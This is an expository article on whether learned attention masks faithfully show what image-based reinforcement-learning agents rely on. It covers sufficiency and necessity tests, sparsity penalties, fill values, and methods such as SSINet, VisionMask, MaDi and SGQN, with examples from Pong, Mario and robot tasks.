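# Do learned attention masks show what a reinforcement-learning agent relies on? Training, sparsity penalties and tests of faithfulness

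## What a mask explanation claims and what would make it faithful

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it when things go well. Many agents work from images, such as the screen of a video game or the camera view of a simulated car, and use a neural network to turn each image into an action. Watching an agent shows what it does, but not which parts of the image made it do so. Agents sometimes earn high scores for reasons that would fail elsewhere, such as a quirk of one opponent. Learned attention masks are meant to show what the agent relies on. A second neural network marks the parts of the image that its makers hope drive the agent's action, and hides the rest.

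People draw several different claims from the same mask image, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another, so it is hard to pin down what the image shows.

### An agent that plays Pong

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen bat a ball back and forth. In the version that the Farama Foundation documents, the agent observes a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, or a little over 100,000 numbers. Its six actions amount to doing nothing, firing, and moving the paddle one way or the other. It gains points when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses them when the ball gets past its own.

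The agent's policy, π, is the function that maps an observation s to a probability for each action. Here that function is a neural network. The agent plays an action, the game moves on, the next observation arrives, and this repeats until the game ends, which completes one episode. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with distant ones usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

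where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that the expected return goes up. Nothing in that objective asks the network to base its actions on the ball.

### Three ways to get an importance picture

A saliency map is any picture that gives each part of an observation an importance score. (Writers on reinforcement learning also call these pictures attention maps or attention masks, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so the name alone does not reveal how someone made one.)

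The maps that take the least computation use gradients. They are based on the derivative of an action's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would move if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. The definition is clear, but the maps are often diffuse. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) pointed out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, a paper on image classifiers, that the gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x + b is w whatever the image x contains, so every image gets the same map.

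Perturbation maps replace the tiny change with a visible one. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small patch of the frame at a time and measure how far the policy's output moves. If I is the frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a soft round spot centred on the pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = I⊙(1−M) + A⊙M

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The importance of that location is

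S(i, j) = ½‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

with π_u standing for the raw action scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. When the spot lands on the Pong ball, the blur smears the ball out and leaves its position less certain. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the frames to 80 by 80 pixels and computed the score at every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map takes 256 altered frames.

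Each of those frames tests a single patch while the rest of the picture stays intact. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) object in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that this ignores combinations of patches, since the policy may not choose the same action when it sees only the high-scoring patches together. Single-patch tests also give two cues low scores when either would be enough, because blurring one of them changes nothing.

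A learned mask comes from a network, the mask generator, that takes in the observation s and outputs a mask m with one value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The product m⊙s keeps the pixels where m is 1 and blacks out those where m is 0. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) trains the generator so that the policy acts on m⊙s much as it acts on s, while the total of m stays small. After training, one pass through the generator gives the mask for a new frame.

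### Four claims from one picture

Suppose the mask for a Pong frame leaves the ball and the agent's paddle visible, and the agent moves its paddle up. The most modest conclusion is that the visible region is **sufficient** for this action, meaning that the policy chooses the same action when shown only that region.

π(m⊙s) ≈ π(s)

To check whether a mask is faithful, one feeds the masked frame to the policy and compares the output with that for the original frame. A looser test requires only that the most probable action stay the same. Both tests can mislead when the policy has no strong preference, which Zuo and colleagues say is common among agents and rare among well-trained classifiers. For example, when the ball is flying away and all actions are about equally good, an almost empty mask may pass.

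A reader may also conclude that the region is **necessary**, so that removing it changes the action. The test inverts the mask:

π((1−m)⊙s) ≉ π(s)

Some studies require more than a changed action. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), a study of image and tabular models, a region counts as necessary only if the output without it falls back to the model's average output when it has no information about the input. Zuo and colleagues train their masks so that the hidden remainder leaves all actions equally likely. If hiding the ball flips the policy from a confident "up" to a confident "down", the action has changed, but the policy is plainly relying on something else.

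Information can be sufficient for an agent's action without being necessary. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, imagine a self-driving car at a junction, where a sign gives the direction and distance to the destination. Car A follows the direction, and picks a turn at random if it cannot see it. Car B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". With the whole sign in view, both cars turn right. The direction is both sufficient and necessary for car A, but for car B either the direction or the distance is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

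The two cars behave identically at this junction while the sign is uncovered, and differ only in what they do with partial information. Beechey and colleagues stress that an ordinary policy does not define this. Training never specified what π should do with a half-hidden observation, so both formulas depend on the fill value that replaces the hidden pixels. Plain multiplication fills with black. Zuo and colleagues got better results by filling with the game's background, but this has side effects. A Pong frame without its ball looks like the pause between two points, for which the policy has presumably learned a response. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a green patch, which removes an object but also gives the classifier evidence of grass.

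The smile classifier in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* shows how much the result can depend on the fill value. The mouth alone was sufficient for the classifier to predict "smiling". In the test of necessity, a generative model filled in the hidden mouth realistically. It kept drawing smiles because the dimples and eyes still implied one, so the classifier still predicted "smiling". Covering the mouth with a black rectangle would have been a different test and might have given a different result. A report of sufficiency or necessity is therefore incomplete unless it states the fill value.

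"**The policy uses the ball**" is a bigger claim than the two formulas make, since they concern only the pixels in a region. The pixels around the ball carry its position, its colour and its contrast with the background, and the policy may respond to any of these. An agent could also steer by the built-in opponent's paddle instead, because it stays near the ball's height. Hiding pixels is a poor way to test the claim. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) observe in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that blurring or masking changes the image without changing the game behind it. The game would not have drawn the resulting frame, so the network's output on it may not mean much.

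To show that an agent uses an object such as the ball, researchers have to move, remove or recolour it in the game, let the game redraw the frame, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They have seldom done this. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 papers that were based on saliency maps, and found that only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

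Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and computed saliency by passing relevance scores backward through the network rather than by learning a mask. About 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. Recolouring the bricks pushed the game scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents towards zero but left those of the A2C and PPO agents roughly unchanged. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, where there was little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The maps had therefore picked out a real dependence, but the recolouring was needed to show it. The test showed a dependence on the colour of the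 bricks, which is a narrower finding than "the policy uses the bricks".

The most ambitious reading is that **the object explains the agent's behaviour over a whole episode**. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But in the saliency maps, almost nothing except the agent's own paddle was salient before the shot, and the ball became salient only afterwards. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable.

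That may well be right, but the maps are not enough to show it. This agent's network carried a memory from frame to frame, and the maps measure only the effect of blurring the current frame. Even when blurring the ball has little effect, what the network stored about the ball a few frames earlier could still influence how the agent moves the paddle. A proper test would have the agent play whole games against an opponent that moves differently, and count kill shots and points.

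Even a region that is truly necessary for an action can be irrelevant to how things turn out. At the junction in Beechey and colleagues' example, both roads to the destination are equally long, so the sign decides which way the car turns and has no influence on how far it drives. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is far away may cost nothing, because the paddle has time to come back. The reverse can happen as well, since, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, remark, delayed rewards that are not visible in the current frame may influence a decision. An episode claim therefore needs full episodes, played with and without the object available, in which the agent lives with the consequences of its changed actions and someone compares the returns. (Masks over time steps, such as the one in the Deep State Identifier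 that *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, pick out the critical moments of an episode and so answer a different question, about when a decision mattered and not about what in the image drove it.)

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language models, distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's decisions, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people.

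An experiment by Greydanus and colleagues illustrates the difference between a mask that looks right and one that is faithful. They added a few "hint" pixels to the top of each Atari frame, which encoded the move that a strong expert agent would make, and trained an agent to predict the expert's moves. The saliency maps indicated that it had learned to read the hints, though in some frames the ball was salient too. For an agent that relied only on the hints, a mask showing the ball and the paddle would look right but be unfaithful. The faithful mask would show only some dots at the top edge, which anyone who didn't know about the hints would take for a bug. When 31 students watched the real agent play Breakout without saliency maps, about two thirds named the ball as its main source of information.

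This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. If people already knew what drives the model, they would not need the explanation, so their approval can only measure plausibility. Huber and colleagues make the same point about user studies of game-playing agents. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

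Work on masks often uses "faithful" more narrowly. Zuo and colleagues call a map faithful if including the important features leads the model to the output (sufficiency) and excluding them prevents it (necessity). Both are worth testing, but a mask can pass both tests and still leave its reader with a false belief about the object in the picture.

### Why masks are small

Neither test requires a mask to be small. A mask that keeps the entire frame passes both, because keeping the whole frame leaves the policy's output unchanged and hiding it leaves the policy with no information. But this mask doesn't show which parts of the frame the policy relies on. More generally, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) observes that, for classifiers, larger sets of features are more likely to be sufficient. People who train masks therefore add a sparsity penalty, a term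 that grows with the area the mask keeps.

Shi and colleagues want the mask to keep as little as possible so that humans can easily understand the decision. Fong and Vedaldi prefer a simple explanation because it is, "hopefully, more interpretable". Both reasons concern the reader, and neither shows that the policy relies on only a small part of the image. The policy's network takes in every pixel of every frame, and it may well add up many weak cues from all over the screen. Raising the penalty and retraining the generator shrinks the mask without changing the policy.

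The area of a mask gives some information about a model when it is compared with masks trained under the same penalties. Dabkowski and Gal trained masks for three image classifiers this way and got slightly larger ones for AlexNet, the weakest of the three, possibly because it needs more of the image to classify it. The area of a single mask, such as one that covers 5% of the screen, mostly reflects the strength of the sparsity penalty.

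Shrinking a mask as far as possible may leave a region that people can't easily interpret. In one of Dabkowski and Gal's examples, the smallest sufficient region of a photograph of seals was a small piece of face with whiskers. The classifier's confidence was over 90% for that region, but a person would have had trouble recognising the animal from it.

If two cues are each sufficient, penalising a mask for its area also favours dropping one of them. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* shows this with a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans. The small sufficient masks marked one or two of the haemorrhages in a scan but never all of them. Masks that also had to be necessary were larger and covered more of the haemorrhages. In Pong, a small sufficient mask could show only the ball even if the policy would play just as well from the opponent's paddle alone.

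## Training a mask for a policy that is already trained

People who want to explain an agent usually already have it and would rather not retrain it, so a post-hoc mask suits them. They record the policy's behavior, freeze its weights, train a mask generator against it, and inspect the resulting masks. Dabkowski and Gal trained such generators for image classifiers in 2017. Shi and colleagues applied the idea to game-playing and driving agents in 2020 with SSINet (self-supervised interpretable network). VisionMask, which Zuo and colleagues presented at IJCAI in 2025, follows much the same steps. However, SSINet and VisionMask use different loss functions, and their masks can support different claims.

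### Recording the policy and freezing it

The training data are pairs of an observation and the action that the policy chose for it. The policy supplies the target output, so nobody has to label the data. Shi and colleagues recorded 50,000 pairs while their trained agents played. Zuo and colleagues used 9,693 pairs from 31 worlds and stages of Super Mario Bros., 10,000 from each of three Atari games, and up to 19,925 from a highway simulator. They trained on 80% of each set and kept the rest for validation and testing.

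The frames come from the agent's own play, so they mostly cover situations the agent tends to get into. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 10,000 frames contain far fewer than 10,000 different situations. Holding out whole episodes for testing is safer than holding out random frames, because a random test frame may have a near-copy in the training set.

The policy's weights are frozen, but the policy still takes part in training the mask generator. The generator outputs a mask, the mask multiplies the frame, and the frozen policy turns the masked frame into an action. Training backpropagates the error in that action through the policy to the generator and updates only the generator's weights. This requires a differentiable policy. Zuo and colleagues call VisionMask model-agnostic, and once trained it needs no access to the agent's internals. But each generator is specific to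 one agent, and if that agent trains for another million steps, it needs a new generator.

### SSINet's loss, term by term

For a single frame, SSINet's generator minimises

½‖π(m⊙s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁

The first term compares the policy's output on the masked frame with its output on the full one. In Duckietown, a driving simulator, the output is two numbers, one for forward speed and one for steering. In the Atari games it is the list of action probabilities. The difference is squared, so small deviations add little to the term. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one action to another adds 0.01, while a switch from certainty about one action to certainty about another adds 1.

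The second term is the sparsity penalty. Mask values lie between 0 and 1, so the norm ‖m‖₁ is their sum. The penalty treats every pixel the same, whether it shows the ball or empty background, so keeping a pixel visible lowers the total loss only if hiding it would raise the first term by more than it reduces the penalty. The weight α sets how much the penalty counts relative to the first term, and Shi and colleagues used 0.04.

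α = 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing how the code computes the norm. The Atari frames have 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056. If the norm is a plain sum, 25 fully visible pixels add as much to the loss as the worst possible mismatch between two sets of action probabilities, so any mask larger than a 5-by-5 square would have a higher loss than an empty one. But the masks for Tennis show both players, the net and the ball, which cover more than 25 pixels. Presumably the code averages over the pixels instead of summing, but anyone reusing α = 0.04 would need to check.

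The multiplication m⊙s also limits what a mask can show. In Tennis, something the agent needs to see is black. Black pixels have the value zero and stay zero whatever the mask value, so the mask has no effect on the policy there and the penalty pushes it to zero. Shi and colleagues avoided this by adding a small value to every pixel. Another limit is that each Atari observation is a stack of four successive frames, which lets the network detect motion, and SSINet applies one mask to all four. The mask can show that a place on the screen mattered, but not in which frame.

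This loss does not include (1−m)⊙s, the frame with the marked region removed. SSINet's training therefore rewards sufficiency but not necessity. If a Pong policy could play equally well from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, the mask with the lowest loss would show only the ball, and only because the ball is smaller.

### Borrowing the agent's encoder

SSINet's generator is a U-Net, a type of network originally designed to outline structures in biomedical images. Its encoder condenses the image into a coarse map of features, and its decoder expands that map into a full-resolution mask. The agent's network also starts with an encoder, followed by two small layers that choose the action. Shi and colleagues reuse the agent's trained encoder in the U-Net and train only the decoder.

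Shi and colleagues expect faster training, because the features already exist, as well as less overfitting and masks that are compatible with the agent. These benefits are plausible, but they don't report a comparison with a generator trained from scratch. They trained the agents themselves, so they could give them encoders of the same design as the U-Net's. Using the method on somebody else's agent would require designing a decoder to fit its encoder.

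A less obvious risk is that the decoder could read the action from the borrowed features and draw a mask whose outline alone pushes the policy towards that action. Two small layers are enough to read the action from those features, so the decoder can do it too. A generator with its own encoder could do the same, but it would first have to learn to predict the action from pixels.

Sharing also makes it harder to tell whether a strange mask reflects a mistake by the policy or by the mask generator. Shi and colleagues trained their driving agent on a simple map called "empty" and then tried it on harder ones. On two of these it got stuck at a corner between grassland and a lake, and the masks drifted from the white edge line to the lake and the grass. They concluded that the agent's attention had shifted to the background, which may be right. But the agent's training included no such corner,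 and neither did the decoder's if the mask data came from the same map. The masks could therefore have drifted because the generator failed, regardless of what the policy was responding to.

A separate encoder has the opposite problem, since it can bring in knowledge that the policy lacks. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) built a mask generator for image classifiers on top of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. Their maps follow object outlines closely, but some of that precision may come from DINOv3 rather than the classifier.

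### Inspecting the result

Shi and colleagues tested the finished generator by having the driving agent complete whole episodes while seeing only masked frames, with 15 episodes on each of ten maps. The masked agent earned a higher return than the original on every map but one. They took this as evidence that the masks keep what is relevant to the task and filter out the rest.

The result raises doubts about the masks' faithfulness, though. If the masks had reproduced the policy's behaviour exactly, they would have reproduced its return as well. The masked agent drove better, so it must have acted differently, most likely because the background no longer disturbed it. In that case, the background had been influencing the original agent, and the masks leave out part of what it relied on. When a mask improves an agent, it is a sign that what the policy relies on differs from what is relevant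 to the task.

Zuo and colleagues used a segmentation model to divide single frames into objects, added up the mask values on each object, and then erased objects to see whether the agent's action changed. In one Mario frame, a brick wall received about 29% of the mask, and erasing it changed the action. Erasing the ground behind Mario did not change the action, which is a useful control because any edit to the frame might have changed it.

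### One mask per action

VisionMask builds on Explainer, a method for image classifiers introduced in *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022). Explainer outputs a mask for every class and merges the masks of the classes that are present in the picture. It is trained so that the frozen classifier predicts the correct labels when given only the merged region, and rates all classes equally likely when given only the rest of the picture. Further loss terms keep the masks small and smooth.

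"Correct" here means matching the human labels, not the classifier's own predictions. When the classifier gets a picture wrong, Explainer's training rewards a mask that would have led the classifier to the right answer. Stalder and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that their classifiers make few mistakes on the training images. They also grant that, in rare cases, Explainer may have learned to detect objects better than the classifier does, and its masks would then be misleading as explanations of the classifier.

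There is no human label for the right move in Super Mario Bros., so VisionMask uses the action that the agent took. For an agent with K possible actions, the generator outputs K masks, and mask mᵢ produces the masked frame

sᵢ = mᵢ⊙s + (1−mᵢ)⊙r

where r is the fill value, by default the game's background. Let zᵢⱼ be the raw score that the policy gives to action j when it sees sᵢ. If the agent chose action a in the full frame, the contrast between actions is, up to a constant factor,

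−log( exp(zₐₐ) / Σⱼ exp(zₐⱼ) ) − log( exp(zₐₐ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢₐ) )

The first part is small when the policy, given the frame masked for the chosen action a, prefers a to every other action. The second part compares the score of a across all K masked frames, and is small when a scores higher with its own mask than with the others. In a frame where Mario runs right, the policy should choose "run right" when given the "run right" mask, but not when given the "jump" mask. Explainer has no such requirement, because it merges the masks of all absent classes and only penalises their area and roughness, without running the classifier on what they reveal.

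The second part of the contrast compares raw scores from different frames, so it depends on their overall level, even though adding the same number to all of a policy's scores for one frame leaves its action probabilities unchanged. Some of the agents use DQN, in which the network estimates the return of each action. For them, the "jump" mask could lower the loss by reducing the estimated return of every action, without making "run right" any less attractive than its alternatives. The published ablations add the other terms one by one but always keep both parts of the contrast, so they don't show how much the second part helps.

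The masks of rejected actions are also easy to overinterpret. Zuo and colleagues start from the idea that a frame contains reasons for several actions, and that each mask can show the reasons for one of them. But when Mario runs right, no part of the loss rewards the "jump" mask for making the policy jump. That mask learns what jumping looks like only from frames in which the agent jumped, so in all other frames it is an extrapolation.

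### Making the remainder useless

VisionMask's other addition for agents comes from Explainer. The policy also sees the inverted frames, in which mask and fill value swap places. If p̃ᵢⱼ is the probability of action j when the region marked by mᵢ is hidden, the loss includes

(1/K²) Σᵢⱼ p̃ᵢⱼ log p̃ᵢⱼ

This is a negative entropy. For each mask it is lowest when all actions are equally likely.

In the Pong example, a mask that shows only the ball leaves the opponent's paddle in the remainder, and the policy can still give "up" a probability near 1 from the remainder alone. Σⱼ p̃ⱼ log p̃ⱼ is then close to 0, whereas a uniform distribution over the six actions would give −log 6 ≈ −1.79. The mask can lower this sum by including the paddle as well. Unless the area term outweighs that reduction, VisionMask's mask will show both the ball and the paddle, where SSINet's shows only one of them.

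This is close to necessity, but it applies to the region as a whole, so a mask that also covers irrelevant background passes equally well until the area term trims it. A uniform output also doesn't mean that the policy lacks information. A racing agent may accelerate by default when it sees nothing of interest, and its output would then become uniform only if the remainder contained something that made accelerating less likely. If the policy's output was already uniform on the full frame, a uniform output on the remainder shows no change.

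The entropy term applies to the masks of all K actions, and for the actions the policy rejects, it works against the contrast. The easiest way to stop the "jump" mask from making Mario run right is to leave it empty, which Zuo and colleagues want to allow. But the remainder of an empty mask is the full frame, for which the policy confidently runs right, and the entropy term penalises that confidence. If the "jump" mask instead covers the evidence for running right, its masked frame contains that evidence, which the contrast penalises. The compromise depends on how the terms are weighted.

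A mask of ones everywhere would satisfy the chosen action's terms, so VisionMask needs an area term too:

(1/K) Σₖ | mean(mₖ) − a_max |

Zuo and colleagues describe a_max as the largest permitted mask area. As printed, however, their formula penalises masks smaller than a_max as well as larger ones.

| | SSINet | Explainer | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | agents | image classifiers | agents |
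| Kept region should reproduce | the policy's output | the human labels | the action taken |
| Hidden remainder | no term | uniform output | uniform output |
| Masks per image | one | one per class | one per action |
| Generator | agent's encoder, new decoder | separate network | separate network |

### Action, probabilities or value

SSINet trains its mask to reproduce the policy's whole output, while VisionMask trains its mask to reproduce the chosen action. The difference matters when the policy is unsure. Suppose it gives "up" a probability of 0.5, "down" 0.3 and "stay" 0.2, and then plays "up". SSINet's first term is zero if the policy gives the same three probabilities on the masked frame. The first part of VisionMask's contrast is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for that mask, but only 0.05 for one that raises "up" to 0.95. VisionMask therefore favours masks that make the policy look more certain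 than it was. These masks suit the question "why this action?", but they hide that the agent nearly did something else.

For continuous actions such as steering, one mask per action isn't an option, and a squared difference like SSINet's is the natural choice. For probabilities there are other distances. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, give a mask a weight proportional to

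exp( −KL( π(s) ‖ π(s_m) ) )

where s_m is the masked frame and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The formula alone would favour a mask that keeps everything. They take their saliency from an existing perturbation method instead of training a generator, and leave numerical tests to later work.

A mask could also be trained to match the agent's value estimate, which is the return it expects from the current state onward. Such a mask would show what makes a situation look good or bad to the agent, which may not be what determines its next action. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine with limited air, a low oxygen bar might reduce the expected score in every frame but change the action only when the submarine needs to surface. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a successor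 to SSINet, also keeps the agent and the encoder fixed and trains only the decoder, but its objective builds on the idea that a cause should help predict its later effects.

The choice between training one mask and training one per action depends on whether different outputs rely on different pixels, as they often do for objects in photographs. When Stalder and colleagues masked pictures of dogs with Explainer's "dog" mask, the classifier's average probability for "dog" fell only from 58.0% to 57.6%. With the "cat" mask it fell to 5.9%. In Pong, however, the same few pixels of the ball support "up" in one frame and "down" in the next, depending on where they are. When the ball is high, there may be no separate region that supports "down", but the "down" mask must still show some part of the frame.

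### One generator, or a fresh mask for each image

A generator is optimised once, during training, and then produces each mask in a single pass, whereas other methods optimise a separate mask for every image. Stalder and colleagues compared a generator, Explainer, with one of these methods, Extremal Perturbations, on 210 pictures. Explainer took 8 seconds, and Extremal Perturbations took almost six hours, or about 100 seconds per picture. Explainer also took up to 12 hours to train, so if training takes the full 12 hours, it saves time overall only after roughly 420 pictures. An agent can produce that many frames in one episode. For a handful of puzzling frames, it's faster to optimise each mask directly.

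Generating a mask in a single pass is fast, but the mask can score lower than one refined for the individual image, at least on the measures used to train the generator. Schinagl and colleagues trained their generator directly on insertion and deletion scores, which track the classifier's confidence as pixels are added or removed in order of importance. One pass took 0.016 seconds and reached an average insertion score of 0.611, where higher is better. Three further training steps on each image raised the score to 0.649 and the time to 0.547 seconds. Optimising a mask entirely separately for each image doesn't always give a better score, since one method that optimises a coarse map this way took more than 13 seconds and also reached 0.611.

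For explanation, what a generator carries over from other images may matter more than the lost points. Zuo and colleagues count this as an advantage over perturbation methods, which they criticize for not accumulating knowledge. But if the ball has mattered in thousands of training frames, a generator may mark it even in a frame where the policy doesn't use it. The sparsity penalty discourages this only on average. For an important frame, such as the one before a crash, it would be sensible to run a few extra training steps on that frame and check whether the mask moves.

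Optimising harder also risks exploiting weaknesses of the network under study. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a generator working pixel by pixel can do this through fine-grained artefacts, so they rank whole regions of a grid during training to make it less likely.

### Joint effects and the case against patches

The main argument for learned masks over patch-by-patch perturbation, raised by Zuo and colleagues, is that perturbing patches one at a time doesn't test them in combination, so the policy may not choose its original action when the resulting map is multiplied into the frame. Training a mask generator includes this test at every step, because the generator hides everything outside the mask at once. In their experiments, VisionMask's masks preserved the action more often than patch-based maps in all six environments.

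The comparison is a little unfair to patch maps. A patch map ranks places in the frame by how sensitive the output is to them. It was not designed to be multiplied into the frame, and its scores have no natural scale as brightness values. Its failure shows that it makes a poor mask, but its ranking may still be right. A learned mask's success also doesn't show that the policy relies on the particular combination of places the mask keeps, because several combinations may be sufficient and the generator returns only one.

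The argument also does not settle whether a mask generator needs to be trained, because it only counts against hiding one patch at a time, and one can hide many at once without a generator. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, do this for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They blur a random selection of regions, measure the squared change in the action, and repeat with new random selections. A region's score is the average squared change over the trials in which it was blurred.

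Blurring random selections of regions would reveal both interchangeable cues in the Pong policy, which blurring one patch at a time misses. Suppose each region has an even chance of being blurred, and the action changes only if both the ball and the opponent's paddle are blurred. Half of the selections that blur the ball also blur the paddle, so the action changes in half of them. Among selections that blur an irrelevant patch of background, the action changes in only a quarter. Both cues therefore stand out, though less clearly than a single necessary cue would.

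Zhang and colleagues found that the share of high-scoring regions that fell on irrelevant background helped predict how well a robot policy would perform in new conditions. Their method has no sparsity penalty to tune and no generator that could mark regions just because it learned to mark similar ones in training. It needs many runs of the policy for each frame, so they score only every few frames and interpolate between them. Because each score is an average over random selections, the map doesn't identify a set of regions that is sufficient on its own. Finding such a set takes a search or a trained generator.

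## Building the mask into the policy

A post-hoc mask confronts a policy with half-hidden frames that it never learned to handle, so the outcome depends on the fill value. Building the mask into the agent avoids this. The mask generator becomes the agent's first stage, everything behind it trains on masked input from the beginning, and a frame with blacked-out areas is then ordinary input. If g stands for everything behind the mask, the policy is

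π(s) = g(m(s)⊙s)

When the mask is part of the policy, no generator has to imitate a finished policy, and the mask shown is the one applied to the frame. A pixel with mask value 0 reaches g as black whatever its colour was, so the agent seemingly cannot have relied on it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue against reading the attention weights of text models as explanations, but they make an exception for models that select a few words and discard the rest, because the selected words are "by construction responsible for model output".

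In practice, hidden pixels usually have other ways to influence the action.

### The mask generator reads the whole frame

The mask m(s) is itself a function of the frame. Writing x for the masked frame m(s)⊙s, the chain rule gives the effect of one pixel on the action:

∂π/∂sᵢ = mᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼ · (∂g/∂xⱼ) · (∂mⱼ/∂sᵢ)

When mᵢ is 0, the first term (the direct route through the mask) vanishes, but the sum (the route through the mask generator) does not. Suppose a Pong mask shows the agent's paddle and hides the opponent's. The generator could still make the agent's paddle a little brighter whenever the opponent's is high, and g could learn to respond to the brightness. In the extreme case, the mask's shape encodes the whole decision, which is leakage. So the mask shows what g received, but the policy also includes the generator, which can respond to what the mask hides.

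*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) puts a mask of this kind in front of agents that control simulated robots from camera images. The mask generator has three convolutional layers and roughly 10,000 parameters, about 0.2% of the agent's total. It ends in a sigmoid, a function whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it never hides a pixel completely. Even if a pixel is dimmed to a tenth of its brightness, a network that can amplify it can still recover its information. Grooten and colleagues also tried binary masks, but found them harder to train.

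### What the mask learns to keep

MaDi has no sparsity penalty. Its generator trains on the loss of the critic, the part of the agent that estimates the return of an action. Hiding a pixel that the critic uses to make good estimates raises this loss, but leaving a useless pixel visible does not in itself. Hiding a useless pixel lowers the loss because of data augmentation, which blends training frames half-and-half with random photographs. A background pixel then changes value each time the same frame is reused, although the correct estimate stays the same, so the critic does better without it.

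Grooten and colleagues tested this by training with and without the photographs, then playing distracting videos in the background. Averaged over six tasks, the return without photographs was 175 for the plain agent and 183 for the agent with a mask. With photographs, the returns were 481 and 664. The mask alone therefore barely improved robustness. A region may stay bright in a MaDi mask because the agent uses it, or because the augmentation did too little to train the generator to dim it. On a real robot arm, which had to reach for a red dot on a monitor, the mask dimmed fewer pixels than in the simulations. Grooten and colleagues suggest that the arm benefits from seeing where the whole screen is. That is possible, but the mask could look the same if the augmentation had trained the generator too weakly. Another type of augmentation gave arguably clearer masks on the same robot but slightly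 lower scores.

MaDi's definition of a distraction also differs from what an explanation needs. A pixel counts as a distraction if it could take any value without changing the optimal policy or its expected return. This concerns the best possible agent, while someone looking at the mask wants to know about the agent that is actually running. The definition also varies one pixel at a time, so it misses redundancy, as single-patch blurring does. Every pixel of a Pong ball could therefore count as a distraction, although the critic's loss would presumably stop the generator from hiding all of them.

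*SGQN*, for saliency-guided Q-networks, often appears next to MaDi as a masking method, although its agent acts on the unmasked frame. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute a gradient-based saliency map of the critic during training and keep only the highest-scoring pixels, which Grooten and colleagues put at often 2% to 5% of the frame. They then add a term to the critic's loss:

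( Q(s, a) − Q(M⊙s, a) )²

where Q is the critic's estimate and M the binary map. A post-hoc method adjusts the mask until it fits the policy, whereas this term adjusts the critic until it fits the mask. It trains sufficiency into the agent, at least for the value estimate. The actor, which chooses the action, is a separate part that shares only the critic's encoder. If the early saliency maps are wrong, the term also teaches the critic to depend on the wrong pixels, and Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reasonably good maps at the start.

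A second addition trains a side branch to predict the saliency map from an augmented frame. Together, the two additions raised the average return on the hardest test from 126 to 747, while either one alone reached only about 370. When the agent runs, the side branch produces a map in the same pass as the action, and Bertoin and colleagues call the agent "interpretable by design". But the map predicts what a gradient method would show, and the action does not have to depend on it, so it needs the same tests as any post-hoc map. Bertoin and colleagues compared the maps by eye, and they concede that their idea of a good visual policy is "strongly grounded in an anthropomorphic point of view".

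A mask can also be built into the agent but trained without any signal from it. Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train their mask generator by reconstructing game frames. Given a source frame and a target frame from the same game, a decoder must redraw the target, using the target's features where its mask is on and the source's features where both frames' masks are off. A sparsity penalty keeps the mask small, so training favors masks that mark only what differs between the frames, such as moving characters, and leave the rest to be copied from the source. The agent then multiplies its own feature maps by the mask before choosing an action.

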